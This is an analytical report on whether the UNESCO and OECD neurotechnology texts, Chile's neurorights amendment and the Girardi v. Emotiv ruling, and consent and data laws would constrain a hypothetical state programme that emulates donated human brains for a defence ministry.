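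The evidence on disclosure is weaker. The May quotations include a duty to ensure transparency and accountability, "particularly in publicly funded initiatives such as brain research and development programs". This matches the opening sentence of paragraph 75 in the August draft word for word, but the quotation ends before the detailed disclosure duty that followed in the draft. The negotiators may have cut that duty, or the journalist may have quoted only the first sentence.

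The May version, which The Sociable quoted, was not final either. It referred to inferences about "cognitive states", but the adopted text has "mental states", so somebody edited the draft again afterwards.

The paragraph numbers also suggest that the general transparency duty survived. In the brochure, the rule on social control is paragraph 75 and the one on tax breaks and grants for innovation is paragraph 79. In the May quotations, three clauses stood between them, on independent oversight, transparency in public programmes, and companies, which would fill paragraphs 76 to 78. If the order stayed the same, the transparency duty is paragraph 77, though the numbering cannot show how detailed it is.

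A "commitment to peace, fairness and justice in society" was also dropped from the list of values. It was one of eight in the August draft, and Feinholz lists seven without it. Its removal probably matters little for arms control, because the two paragraphs under that heading were about coercion, freedom of thought and inequality, and didn't mention armies or war.

The best outside evidence comes from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which held a conference on neurotechnology and security on 24 November 2025, less than two weeks after the adoption. Chneiweiss was one of the speakers. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026) lists the UNESCO Recommendation among existing efforts and then says that governance efforts "have not, so far, considered the military application of neurotechnology". That would be an odd description of a text with a substantial military section. But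 the sentence covers a whole group of initiatives, and UNIDIR could easily have ignored a passing reference to military risks.

The chapter titles also give some reason for caution. The August draft had a chapter called "Cybersecurity", while Feinholz's outline of the later draft has one called "Security". The title was probably just shortened, because the brochure mentions only cybersecurity standards, but the broader wording could make room for military matters.

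It is unclear why the text changed. A search in December 2026 found no public record naming a delegation that objected to the military passages. Bulgaria (2024) sent comments that December calling human rights the Recommendation's "primary and most crucial purpose", but this does not explain what happened to the weapons clause. Governments may have wanted to protect their defence programmes, or may have thought UNESCO was the wrong place to negotiate about weapons.

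### Smaller changes that matter to a state

Some less noticeable edits could affect the test programme more than the loss of the weapons clause. In the August draft, the experts wanted national laws to "require explicit opt-in for any data sharing". In the adopted version, as the brochure describes it, governments should require explicit opt-in "or a legal basis" for collecting, processing, modifying or sharing neural data. Horiuchi gives the same two alternatives. A government, unlike a company, can write the law that gives it a legal basis.

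The wording on enforcement also became milder. The August draft called for oversight mechanisms to "enforce adherence" to the restrictions on use, but by May they were only to "foster adherence". The August draft also said that member states "shall" advance the ethics of neurotechnology, while the May quotation says "should". On surveillance of mental states, the brochure adds the qualification "arbitrary and/or unlawful", which appears in neither draft. That qualification could help a security service defend monitoring people under a statute.

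Some of the changes were less favourable to governments. The text described the oversight mechanisms as "independent" by May, but not in August. The section on enhancing healthy people also became stricter. The August draft asked only that national policies respect human rights and not worsen inequality. The adopted text says governments should prohibit any pressure on people to use enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a law-firm summary. So the negotiators were willing to add prohibitions, at least for practices that few governments would openly defend.

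### What the institute and the ministry would have to do

Nothing in the confirmed text forbids the test programme. The models go to a defence ministry, but the phrase "peaceful use" does not clearly rule this out, because "peaceful" can be read in different ways in diplomacy. In space law, the United States has long taken it to mean "non-aggressive" rather than "non-military". A ministry that used its ten models as analysts or engineers could plausibly call that peaceful.

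Even if the weapons clause had been kept, it would not have covered most of the programme, because an emulated engineer is not a weapon aimed at anyone's nervous system. The clause would have applied if the ministry had used the models to test a drug or device for disabling enemy soldiers' brains. That use is plausible and nasty, but the main fear behind an emulation race is that one state will gain a vast supply of skilled labour.

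The donors' consent is a bigger problem for the institute. The May draft requires consent to be "prior, free and informed" and to follow detailed information about purposes and possible outcomes. A form that mentions only "brain research" does not meet that standard. Under the adopted rule on data, the institute would also need the donors' explicit agreement or a legal basis before it gave their connectomes to the ministry. The donors can no longer agree, so the government would have to find a legal basis. If no existing law would do, it could ask parliament for a new one. Debate on such a bill might reveal the programme in a democracy, but an authoritarian government could issue a secret decree instead.

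The most demanding duty in the May quotations is that governments should carry out regular and comprehensive human rights impact assessments for neurotechnology that they "develop, design, deploy, use, sell, operate or procure". The quoted sentence has no exception for defence. The institute develops the technology and the ministry uses it, so both would need an assessment if running the models counts as neurotechnology. But the quoted clause does not require anyone to publish the results or to stop if they are bad.

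Project-by-project disclosure would have been much more awkward for them. If the August wording had survived intact, the institute would have had to publish its intended uses, and an honest statement would have mentioned the ministry. Rivals would then have known about the programme from the start. To stay silent, the government would have had to invoke the phrase "wherever possible" or the allowance for sensitive information. The general duty of transparency requires less. A government could meet it with an annual report on its brain research that lists "human connectomics" only as a budget line.

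One provision does incidentally cover running the models. Inside Privacy reports that under this provision governments should limit the environmental footprint of neurotechnology, including the large data centres that process neural data. The ministry's 200,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 140 megawatts for the chips alone. Buying renewable electricity would probably satisfy the rule, and would not delay anyone who already had the chips.

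Other provisions would help the institute. According to the brochure, paragraph 71 encourages investment in neurotechnology research for the public good, and paragraph 79 recommends tax incentives, grants and awards, especially for medical applications. In the August draft, governments would also set up secure repositories of neural data and reduce obstacles to sharing it across borders. Mapping a human brain is legitimate medical research, so the institute could apply for this support without lying about its work, as long as it left out the ministry's role.

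The confirmed provisions would require better consent, a legal basis for the handover and more careful handling of the data. A well-organised government could meet these requirements while it was still building the microscopes.

### Assessments without inspectors

UNESCO's main tool for helping governments is the Readiness Assessment Methodology. In the August and May drafts, it is meant to measure how prepared a country is at a given moment, along several dimensions. A second tool, the Ethical Impact Assessment, is for judging particular technologies throughout their life cycle. The drafts also included plans for a method for evaluating whether policies work, a research observatory, and a platform where governments and experts could exchange ideas. Inside Privacy confirms that the assessment tools and training programmes remain part of UNESCO's plans.

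An ethical impact assessment could help in the test programme if the institute carried it out before scanning anyone. A competent assessor would ask who was going to use the models, which some of the scientists might not already know. A readiness assessment would be less likely to uncover anything, because it looks at a country's laws and institutions and officials supply much of the information. Neither tool gives UNESCO a right to enter a laboratory or see a classified budget.

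Searches in December 2026 found no completed national neurotechnology readiness assessment and no published ethical impact assessment using the new method. The visible activity on neurotechnology in 2026 has mostly been explanation, such as the national commissions' brochure. One year is not long for this kind of work, and UNESCO has done it before. Infomediu reports that UNESCO is helping more than 80 countries put its 2021 recommendation on artificial intelligence into national law.

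The Recommendation is most likely to gain legal force through national law. Horiuchi calls it authoritative but non-binding, and the blog Inside Privacy expects that it could become a starting point for legislation or support cases under existing privacy law. The blog cites the EU's AI Act as a precedent, saying it drew partly on UNESCO's 2021 AI recommendation. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted its recommendation. Any influence must have come through earlier drafts of UNESCO's text or later amendments to the Act.

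UNESCO's constitution does impose one binding duty. Every member state must submit a new recommendation to its "competent authorities", often a ministry or parliament, within a year of the end of the conference that adopted it. The deadline for the neurotechnology recommendation was mid-November 2026. States must also report to UNESCO on what they have done, but a government can comply by sending the text to parliament and reporting that parliament took no action. Unlike the OECD, UNESCO does not require a state to sign up to a recommendation before these duties apply, so a government may have to report on a text it never liked.

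### The United States on its way out

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, four months before the General Conference ordered work on the Recommendation. On 22 July 2025, two months after negotiators agreed on the draft, the State Department announced that the country would leave again. It objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes, to UNESCO's emphasis on the UN's development goals, and to the admission of Palestine as a member. It did not cite neurotechnology. The United States remains a member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

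The American position on the neurotechnology text itself is less clear. The General Conference can adopt a recommendation by simple majority, without every government's support. The brochure's statement that "194 Member States" adopted the text therefore does not show how American delegates voted, or whether they voted.

From January 2027, the United States will have no duty to report to UNESCO, and the Recommendation will no longer be addressed to it as a member. That leaves a large gap in what supporters of the Recommendation call a global standard. Radu puts the American share of neurotechnology patent applications between 2000 and 2020 at 47%, and China's at 10%. These figures show how much of the industry is American, but they are a poor guide to brain emulation because most of the patents concern devices. UNESCO will also lose about 8% of its budget, which will make it harder to carry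 out dozens of national assessments.

In a race between the United States and China, the OECD text probably commits only the United States, and from January the UNESCO text will be addressed only to China. Chinese officials will then be able to excuse ignoring UNESCO's principles on the grounds that their rival is not covered, as American officials already can with the OECD's.

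## What are neurorights, and what has Chile's constitution changed?

Neurorights are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind. Much of their appeal is that citizens can ask a court to enforce a constitutional right, whereas nobody can sue a government for ignoring the OECD or UNESCO texts. Chile has gone furthest with neurorights. It amended its constitution in 2021, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered an American company to delete a former senator's brain data. But the amendment is shorter and vaguer than its reputation suggests, and the judges relied heavily on other laws.

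### Two lists from 2017

Legal writers had argued for a right to control one's own mind since at least the early 2000s. In 2017, Ienca and Andorno turned the argument into a list of four rights in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*.

Cognitive liberty, as they use the term, is the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology. Mental privacy protects people against illegitimate access to information from their brains, including signals they give off unknowingly. Mental integrity protects them from harmful tampering, but a breach requires someone to access and manipulate neural signals directly, without consent, and to cause physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity protects a person's identity and habitual preferences from changes that others make without consent, even if no harm follows. One of their examples is magnetic stimulation,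 which researchers had used to make volunteers more receptive to criticism of their country.

The other founding text, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), came from a group of neuroscientists, engineers and ethicists who met at Columbia University in May 2017. It covered privacy, identity and agency, augmentation, and bias. The group wanted neural data to stay private unless a person explicitly opted in to sharing it. They also wanted treaties to protect identity (which they equated with bodily and mental integrity) and agency (the ability to choose one's own actions). The group called these protections "neurorights".

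Rafael Yuste, the Columbia neuroscientist who led the group, later took a list of five rights to Chile. The list split identity and free will into separate rights and turned the group's concerns about augmentation and bias into rights.

| Right | What it protects | Could the test programme breach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive liberty | Freedom to refuse coercive neurotechnology | Only if the ministry used such technology on living people |
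| Mental privacy | Control over information from one's brain | Yes |
| Mental integrity | Freedom from harmful, unauthorised tampering with the brain | Probably not, since the donors are dead |
| Psychological continuity, or personal identity | Remaining the same person, without imposed changes | Arguably |
| Free will | Making one's own decisions | Not directly |
| Fair access to augmentation | A fair chance to benefit from mental enhancement | Not directly |
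| Protection from bias | Fair treatment by algorithms and devices | Not directly |

Mental privacy is the most relevant neuroright. A consumer headset picks up a blurred electrical signal through the skull, whereas a successful emulation would hold the donor's memories, and the ministry could ask it about them. Yuste and Goering wanted consent forms to specify who will use the data, for what purposes and for how long, but the donors' "brain research" forms specify none of these. Ienca and Andorno point out that someone can breach mental privacy by getting into a research database, without going near the brain that produced the data. By either standard, the institute would breach the donors' privacy when it handed over the models, assuming the right survives their deaths.

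The right to mental integrity is a poor fit for brain slicing. Slicing alters the brain drastically, but a preserved brain has no signals left to manipulate. The right would protect living volunteers if the institute put probes in their brains to collect recordings. An emulation might have its own claim to the right, but neither list was written for software.

It is harder to judge whether emulation would violate a right to identity. Copying a person does not change the original, so it would not breach psychological continuity as Ienca and Andorno define it. Yuste and Goering worried more broadly that neurotechnology could undermine "an understanding of individuals as entities bound by their bodies". A ministry running an emulation of a dead donor on its servers would undermine that understanding. Neither list of neurorights includes a right not to be copied.

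Yuste and Goering reported hearing staff at two US defence and intelligence research agencies discuss giving soldiers and analysts enhanced mental abilities, and could easily imagine an "augmentation arms race". They called for strict regulation of military uses and for an international convention listing prohibited acts, with a UN working group to review compliance and recommend sanctions. They also warned that outright bans could push some technologies underground. The convention they proposed could come much closer to restraining a race than the OECD or UNESCO texts, but states have not adopted one.

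Ienca and Andorno do not treat mental privacy as absolute. They see a reasonable case for compulsory brain scans under a court warrant when the police suspect a serious crime. They quote the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe, who would allow no exceptions, even for the military or national security. But they leave the question to public debate, and a government that feared losing a race to emulate the human brain would ask for an exception.

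### How Chile amended its constitution

Guido Girardi, a doctor who was then a senator, began working with Yuste in 2019. In October 2020, he and four other senators from left- and right-wing parties proposed a constitutional amendment and a longer bill to put it into practice.

Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri (2026) report in *Neuroderechos en Chile* that the Senate approved the amendment by 37 votes to none in principle and 39 to none in detail. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle by 143 to none, with one abstention. They find the unanimity worrying because it suggests that few legislators examined what the text would do. President Sebastián Piñera signed the amendment on 14 October 2021, and it appeared in the official gazette on 25 October.

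The amendment's sponsors had wanted to add Yuste's five rights to the constitution, but Congress struggled to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts" and settled for much more general wording. The published text, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), adds two sentences to article 19 number 1, which already protected life and physical and psychic integrity. The first requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and integrity. The second leaves later legislation to set the requirements, conditions and restrictions for using technology on people, and says that legislation must "especially" protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

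The text does not contain the word "neurorights". It also does not specify what consent a researcher needs, which authority is in charge or what happens to an offender, all of which Congress left for later.

The Chilean senators were thinking about devices that read living brains, and two phrases in the text would matter a great deal to an emulation project. Later legislation is to regulate the use of technology "on people", which describes an implant much better than an emulation running on a defence ministry's computer. The text also protects brain *activity* but, unlike UNESCO's definition, doesn't mention structure, so it may not cover a connectome.

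### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi tested the amendment himself. He bought an Insight, a wireless headset that records the brain's electrical activity, from the website of Emotiv, a company in San Francisco. The headset arrived on 21 March 2022. He opened an account, accepted the company's terms and chose the free licence over the paid one. The software stored his recordings in Emotiv's cloud, and he could not export them under the free licence.

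He then brought a *recurso de protección*, a fast procedure for people who say that an unlawful or arbitrary act has violated or threatened certain constitutional rights. He listed hacking, re-identification, surveillance and unauthorised reuse as dangers. He asked the court to order Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy, stop selling the headset in Chile until it had done so, and delete his data.

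Emotiv answered that Girardi had expressly agreed to all of this and that the dangers he alleged were hypothetical. The company said he could withdraw consent at any time, but had never asked to and had not replied to its emails. It also said it used only anonymised data for research, which it regarded as statistics outside Chile's data-protection law.

Girardi lost at the Santiago Court of Appeals in May 2023. The Supreme Court overturned that decision on 9 August, in Corte Suprema de Chile (2023). The judges quoted the new constitutional text, called it "a direct mandate of protection" and cited several international instruments, including two earlier UNESCO declarations. But on the central question of consent, they relied on Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on research involving humans.

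Under that statute, researchers need prior, express and informed consent, and must ask again if the terms of the research change significantly. The judges held that anonymising the data did not free Emotiv from this duty. A customer who accepts a device's terms has not agreed to take part in research, and the company needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research. Data collected for one purpose should not be used for another without the person's knowledge and approval.

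The judges also wanted the authorities to examine this kind of technology before anyone sold it in Chile. They found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to integrity and privacy by selling the headset without all the relevant authorisations and without an evaluation by the health authority. The customs service had told the court that the device needed an import certificate, which nobody could find.

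Girardi got only part of what he asked for. The judges ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset, and told the health and customs authorities to assess the product. They did not suspend sales or order a new privacy policy, and the deletion order did not cover other customers' data.

Commentators have sometimes read more into the judgment than it contains. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, by Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, attributes a phrase about the "neurorights at stake" to the judgment's eighth paragraph, but the word "neurorights" appears nowhere in the judgment.

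### What happened to the headset and the bill

The health authority assessed the headset in 2024 and concluded that it was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use and not for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* explains that this put the headset outside the authority's ordinary jurisdiction. The authority's position had barely changed, since it had already told the courts that the headset needed no health authorisation. An institute that only scans preserved tissue would be even further outside the authority's remit.

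The bill that might settle who regulates such products started alongside the amendment in 2020. It has passed the Senate and, at last report, was still before Congress. Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to be revived, but in April 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies heard presentations on it and scheduled a session with experts, including Yuste, for the following week. In September, *Neuroprotección* (Arab, 2026) still called "neuroprotection" the principle missing from Chile's digital policy.

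The bill would require strict, specific consent, treat neural data as sensitive, and extend the 2006 research statute to neuroscience and neurotechnology. According to La Tercera's *Neurodatos*, a Senate committee agreed early on to give neural data the same status as organs, so that nobody could trade in the data. Yuste and Goering had made the same comparison in 2017, citing the American ban on selling organs.

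People may donate organs but not sell them, so applying the organ rule to emulation could stop a company from buying connectomes while leaving the institute free to give them to the ministry. The consent rules would be more of an obstacle to that transfer.

### Are neurorights worth having?

Belisario and colleagues think the amendment was unnecessary. Chile's constitution already protected psychic integrity, privacy and personal data, and statutes covered consent to research and medical treatment. They argue that a machine that reads thoughts threatens the existing right to privacy but doesn't create a new right, just as a new weapon doesn't change the right to life.

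Ienca and Andorno reply that ordinary privacy rules protect information that is already outside the person. Brain data is hard to separate from the neural processing that produces it, so they argue that the law has to protect that processing too. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues add that neither Chile's 1999 data law nor the European Union's much stricter regulation lists neural data as a special category. These are good reasons to update a data-protection statute, as Chile did in 2024 with a general overhaul, but less obviously reasons to amend a constitution. For emulation, the critics' approach may even protect more, because a general right to the protection of personal data applies to a connectome linked to a named person whether or not it counts as "brain activity".

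A related complaint is that the terms are too vague to apply. Belisario and colleagues call "neurorights" a slogan without a precise theory, and cite López Silva's objection that people, not brains, have emotions and freedom. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues favour reading "brain activity" broadly enough to include mental life, though they accept that lawyers need to develop the concepts further. Ienca and Andorno anticipated the problem and adopted a test under which a new human right must be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Their three-part definition of mental integrity meets this test fairly well. Congress enacted less precise wording, so the criticism applies more to Chile's text than to the original proposal.

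The worry about research concerns the bill, which critics say defines neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and routine monitoring during surgery. If doctors needed explicit consent every time, they could not use these methods on a patient unconscious after a stroke. A ban on brain-computer interfaces for people who cannot consent might take away a paralysed patient's only means of communication. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues defend the consent rules as a sensible response to the risks of recreational devices. They may be right, but an exception for medical care would probably help patients who cannot consent, and the deputies still have time to write one.

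The critics of the Emotiv judgment have the better case. A data-protection statute already gave people a right to have their data deleted, and Belisario and colleagues think the court should have relied on it. Instead, the judges used a research statute without explaining how it applies to a company like Emotiv, and gave the health authority a task with no clear legal basis. The critics also object that the lawsuit was staged, since Girardi had helped write the amendment and chose to expose himself to the risk. Test cases are often staged, so this objection has little bearing on whether the judges got the law right.

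Stanford Law School defends the amendment by arguing that it gives information from the brain a constitutional status of its own, even if ordinary law could have produced the same order. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues defend the ruling as groundbreaking, though they too regret that the judges did not say exactly what protects neural data. Stanford's argument matters more for a state programme, because Congress can repeal a research statute with an ordinary majority but needs a larger one to change the constitution.

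### Beyond Chile

The idea has spread, mostly as proposals. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul added neurorights to its constitution in December 2023. An Argentine bill, *Ley de protección de la actividad cerebral, privacidad mental y neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), would protect mental privacy, identity and cognitive liberty by regulating technologies that record, decode or alter "neural signals". A Colombian bill that would set principles for neuroscience research and the use of neurotechnology reached a Senate committee in August 2025 (Senado, 2025). Interest extends to Europe, and Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026) compare Chile with Uruguay, Spain and Italy.

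US states have acted before the federal government, and they have treated neural data as a consumer issue. Colorado and California added it to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own measures in 2025. These laws mainly restrict what companies may do with people's data. California's privacy act, for instance, applies to for-profit businesses. States also cannot regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress, so their laws could not stop a Pentagon emulation programme, although they might make a contractor's work more difficult.

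Their definitions would make these laws hard to enforce even against a contractor. California, Colorado and Connecticut define neural data as information from measuring the *activity* of the nervous system. A company that scanned preserved brains for the Pentagon could argue that it had measured no activity. The Argentine bill has a similar weakness, because dead tissue gives off no signals to record.

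Three Democratic senators introduced a federal bill, the MIND Act, in September 2025. It would require the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, to study how the law should protect neural data and report to Congress. Unlike most American measures, it also addresses the government's own conduct, by providing for guidance to federal agencies on buying and using neurotechnology. But the bill would not create neurorights, and guidance for agencies is much weaker than a right that citizens could enforce in court.

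### The test programme in a Chilean court

If the institute and the ministry were Chilean, the amendment would apply to them in a way the California law could not, because Chile's constitution binds every organ of the state, including the armed forces. This would be true even if the government claimed exceptions for security.

Someone would still have to sue. The *recurso de protección* is for people whose own rights are at risk, although anyone may file on their behalf. A citizen who merely disapproved of emulation would probably fail. The donors are dead, and it is doubtful whether their rights survive them. Their living relatives have a more promising argument, because an emulation would remember the people its donor had lived with, and they have privacy rights of their own. A widow could argue that the ministry now held a detailed record of her marriage and could question the emulation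 about it.

She would then have to show that the ministry had breached one of those rights. The government's lawyers would say that the amendment does not cover a connectome because it records structure. Her lawyers could reply that learning changes the synapses, so the structure is partly a record of past brain activity. They could also cite Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues, who argue that structural brain data deserve stronger protection than fleeting signals because they reveal lasting characteristics. The judges have not ruled on this, or on information that software infers from brain data. An emulation's answers would be an extreme case of such information.

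Consent would be a stronger argument. In the Emotiv case, the judges required specific consent for research and objected to using data for a purpose the person had not approved. Giving a defence ministry the donors' brains as working software is a much clearer example of unapproved use than anything Emotiv did. If the judges applied the research statute to people who had died, the "brain research" forms would be a serious problem.

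A successful claim could also set the programme back more than it did Emotiv. A company that deletes a customer's recordings can ask to record him again, but the institute destroys each brain as it scans it. If a court ordered the institute to delete a connectome and the model built from it, the institute would need a new donor and another year of scanning. The appeal court can also suspend a project while it considers a case.

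There are several ways around this. The Emotiv order covered one person's data, so one widow's case might remove only one of the ten models. The ministry could keep a secret copy, and the judges have no inspectors to look for it. Congress could pass a statute allowing the research, since the amendment leaves the conditions to legislation. Judges could still ask whether that statute protected brain activity well enough. The institute could also recruit new donors with a consent form that disclosed more.

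The main weakness is that the widow has to know about the programme. She has 30 days to file, usually counted from when she learns of the act she is challenging. The institute would have no customers, unlike Emotiv, which sold its headset on a public website. Even the case against Emotiv depended on a buyer who had helped write the amendment.

Chile is unlikely to join the race anyway. Its economy produces roughly $330 billion a year, so a $100 billion connectome would cost about 30% of a year's output. Its courts could protect Chilean donors and act against a foreign company operating there, but they could not order the American or Chinese government to delete a model on its own servers.

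Chile's approach could restrain a race only if the competing states adopted something similar. In the United States, that would normally take a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, unless judges found the same protection in existing rights. Chinese courts cannot strike down government acts as unconstitutional, so a similar amendment would have far less effect there. Chile's legislators passed their amendment with no votes against in either house, and they had no emulation programme to give up.

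## Do these protections cover the brains that would be scanned?

Neurotechnology rules mostly protect living people who use devices. These people can read a consent form, take the headset off and go to court, as Girardi did in Chile. An emulation programme would need few such people. It would develop its methods on animals, take some tissue and recordings from surgical patients, and then scan the brains of the dead. It might also use laboratory-grown brain tissue. If it succeeded, it would produce software that might itself be a person, and nobody wrote these rules with such software in mind.

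### Dead donors

An official who wanted to apply the OECD's data principles to the dead could reasonably do so. The OECD defines neurotechnology by its use on the neural systems of "natural persons", and in most legal systems people stop being natural persons when they die. But a preserved brain did belong to a natural person, and the OECD's definition of personal brain data refers to an "individual" without requiring that individual to be alive. UNESCO's definition of neural data is easier to apply to the dead, because the drafters removed the reference to a living organism.

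However, both texts protect people largely by giving them choices. The OECD wants individuals to have options for "accessing, amending and deleting" their data. UNESCO's August 2024 draft includes a right to withdraw from using neurotechnology "at any time". A dead donor can't exercise these choices, and neither text names anyone to act for the dead. The UNESCO draft does mention surrogate consent, guided by the best interests of the person affected, but a dead person's best interests are hard to determine.

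National law fills some of the gap. The preamble to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) excludes the data of dead people but lets member states make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, while France lets people leave instructions about their data. An institute in Denmark could avoid the restrictions by storing its donors' brains for ten years before scanning them, but that would be a long delay in a race.

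| | A dead person's data | Brain tissue for research |
|---|---|---|
| England | Data-protection law covers only the living | Requires consent from the donor, or from a representative or relative after death |
| United States | Federal research rules cover only living subjects; health-privacy rules last 50 years but mainly bind hospitals and insurers | State laws allow the donor or the family to make a gift for research |
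| China | Close relatives may ask to see, correct or delete it, unless the deceased arranged otherwise | Requires the donor's written agreement or will; if the donor never refused, close family may decide jointly |

On paper, China gives a dead donor's family more say over data than England or the United States does. But a family that tried to use this right against the defence ministry would probably fail.

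In England, anyone who uses human tissue for research without the necessary consent can go to prison for up to three years. But that law covers the tissue, not images of it. Once the institute has scanned a brain, everything valuable is in the data, and English law protects dead people's data less than their tissue.

Laboratories routinely study brain tissue without knowing whose it was. For *Cell-type-informed genotyping of mosaic focal epilepsies*, researchers in Boston compared tissue from surgical patients, who had given written consent, with tissue from four people who had died without neurological disease, one of them a 15-year-old girl. A brain bank in Maryland supplied the dead people's tissue without identifying details, and a university ethics board approved the research. Withholding identities is sensible for studying genes in epilepsy, but a laboratory that receives an unnamed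 brain can't easily ask the family about a new use, such as emulation.

However, banked brains might not be good enough for emulation. Banks usually immerse a whole or half brain in formalin, and specialists disagree about how well this preserves the deeper parts before the cells decompose. Researchers can pump fixative through an animal's blood vessels immediately after death, but according to Harvard this is not possible with human patients. A state that wanted brains in much better condition would have to solve that problem and probably arrange each donation in advance. The consent rules would then have more effect, because the institute would be dealing with a living person who could ask questions and refuse.

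### Does "brain research" include running a copy?

The ten donors in the test programme signed a form that mentioned only "brain research". A reasonable argument for forms like this is that scientists can't predict every use of a sample, and asking donors again each time would stop a lot of useful work.

In November 2025, participants at a meeting on neural organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, discussed the same problem. Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* reports that they disagreed about how specific consent should be and reached no consensus. Some donors who accept general stem-cell research might object to brain organoids, to putting them into animals, or to using them as computers. The participants also discussed donors who worry that an organoid might keep some of their memories, a fear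 the participants considered scientifically implausible.

Broad consent is tolerable for donated tissue because no one experiences what later happens to it. A working emulation might have experiences, and it would remember the donor's childhood, since emulation aims to preserve memories. Consent to "brain research" plausibly covers slicing and mapping the brain, and it might cover a short scientific test of the model. It does not cover putting the model to work for a defence ministry, because that is not research and a donor would not have expected it from the consent form.

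Something similar has already happened with bodies. In 2016 Reuters reported that the US Army had used more than 20 donated bodies in blast experiments without the consent of the donors or their families. One was the body of Doris Stauffer, whose son had donated it in the hope that scientists would study her brain for Alzheimer's disease. The army had relied on assurances from the company that supplied the bodies. In 2019, long after the experiments had ended, a jury awarded $58 million to ten people who had sued the company and its owner.

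### Tissue and recordings from living patients

Surgical patients have much better protection, and an emulation programme would probably need some of these patients. The largest human sample, the cubic millimetre from an epilepsy operation, came from the left temporal lobe of a 45-year-old woman. Surgeons removed it to reach diseased tissue underneath. A team from Harvard and Google mapped it and published the results in 2024 in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues).

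The team cut the sample into 5,019 slices, each about 34 nanometres thick. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Jain (2024), in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain*, compares the sample to half a grain of rice and says the imaging alone took 326 days. At that speed, one microscope would need roughly 900,000 years to image a whole brain.

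Blakely and Januszewski write in *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) that patients "anonymously donated this tissue, which is normally discarded". They also name the hospital that worked with the team, and the published details include the woman's age, sex and illness. A stranger could hardly identify her from these details, so the map is probably not "personal brain data" in the OECD's sense. But it does fit UNESCO's definition of neural data, which Feinholz says the Recommendation treats as personal and sensitive.

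The team put all the data online, where anyone can browse it or apply to help correct it. By May 2024 people had opened the viewer more than 100,000 times. The secure repositories in UNESCO's August draft would instead have "tiered access". Nobody can read a memory out of a cubic millimetre of cortex, so the openness has probably done the woman no harm, and it has helped many scientists. Releasing a whole connectome this way would be a terrible idea. The open data also lets a state programme study the best human sample without asking any patient for anything.

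*An in vitro whole-cell electrophysiology dataset of human cortical neurons* describes a fuller form of consent. Thirty-five patients in Toronto agreed in writing to the use of their tissue and to the sharing of the data, along with their age, sex, seizure history and medication. The researchers measured the electrical behaviour of individual neurons in the removed tissue, which they couldn't have done in a preserved brain.

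The norms apply most clearly to recordings made inside the living brain. UNESCO's August draft calls for special attention to consent from children in epilepsy monitoring units, where doctors may record from the brain for days. Withdrawal of consent is still hard to honor once the institute has used a patient's recordings to tune its model. Deleting the recordings doesn't undo the tuning, and removing one patient's influence might require redoing it.

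None of this would delay a well-funded state for long. It would need clear forms, competent ethics boards and enough willing patients, and large hospitals already have all three.

### Flies, fish and mice

Most research in this field uses animals, and the norms hardly apply to them. UNESCO's August draft "focuses on humans only", though it acknowledges that animal research raises important considerations. The OECD's term "natural persons" also excludes animals.

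Researchers use animals partly because they can record from a living brain and then slice up the same brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* describes how a team recorded a mouse's neurons responding to visual stimuli, then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope to map its wiring. The tissue measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres. In 1979 Francis Crick gave almost exactly this, the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons, as his example of asking for the impossible. Researchers could use such paired recordings and maps to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure, which they would have to do with brains from dead donors.

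The equipment and software used on animal brains also carry over to human tissue. According to *On human nanoscale synaptome*, imaging a whole fly brain produced about 106 terabytes, while imaging one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex produced more than 2 petabytes and took five microscopes almost six months. A laboratory that can handle the mouse data has learned much of what it needs for human tissue. Google built Neuroglancer, the program that displays the woman's cortex, for the fly.

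The norms might not apply until late in a programme. Suppose a state starts in 2027 and finishes in 2048, in line with Schons's guess, and needs whole human brains only for the last five years. The norms would barely apply during the first 16 of those 21 years, or during the first 11 if the state needed human brains for the last ten. These are rough guesses, and small human samples would bring in the consent rules earlier. But by the time the institute approached its first donor, the state would already have the microscopes, the software and the trained staff. Officials would find it much harder to stop the programme at that point than to refuse it money at the start.

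There is a decent argument for applying UNESCO's text sooner. Feinholz says that it considers neurotechnology over its whole life cycle, starting with the "early stages of conception", and the August draft went back as far as mining the materials. A mouse project that a state designed as a rehearsal for human emulation could count as an early stage of human neurotechnology. But someone would have to show that the project had that purpose. A mouse connectome is also very useful for ordinary neuroscience, so the state could truthfully cite that use and not mention human emulation.

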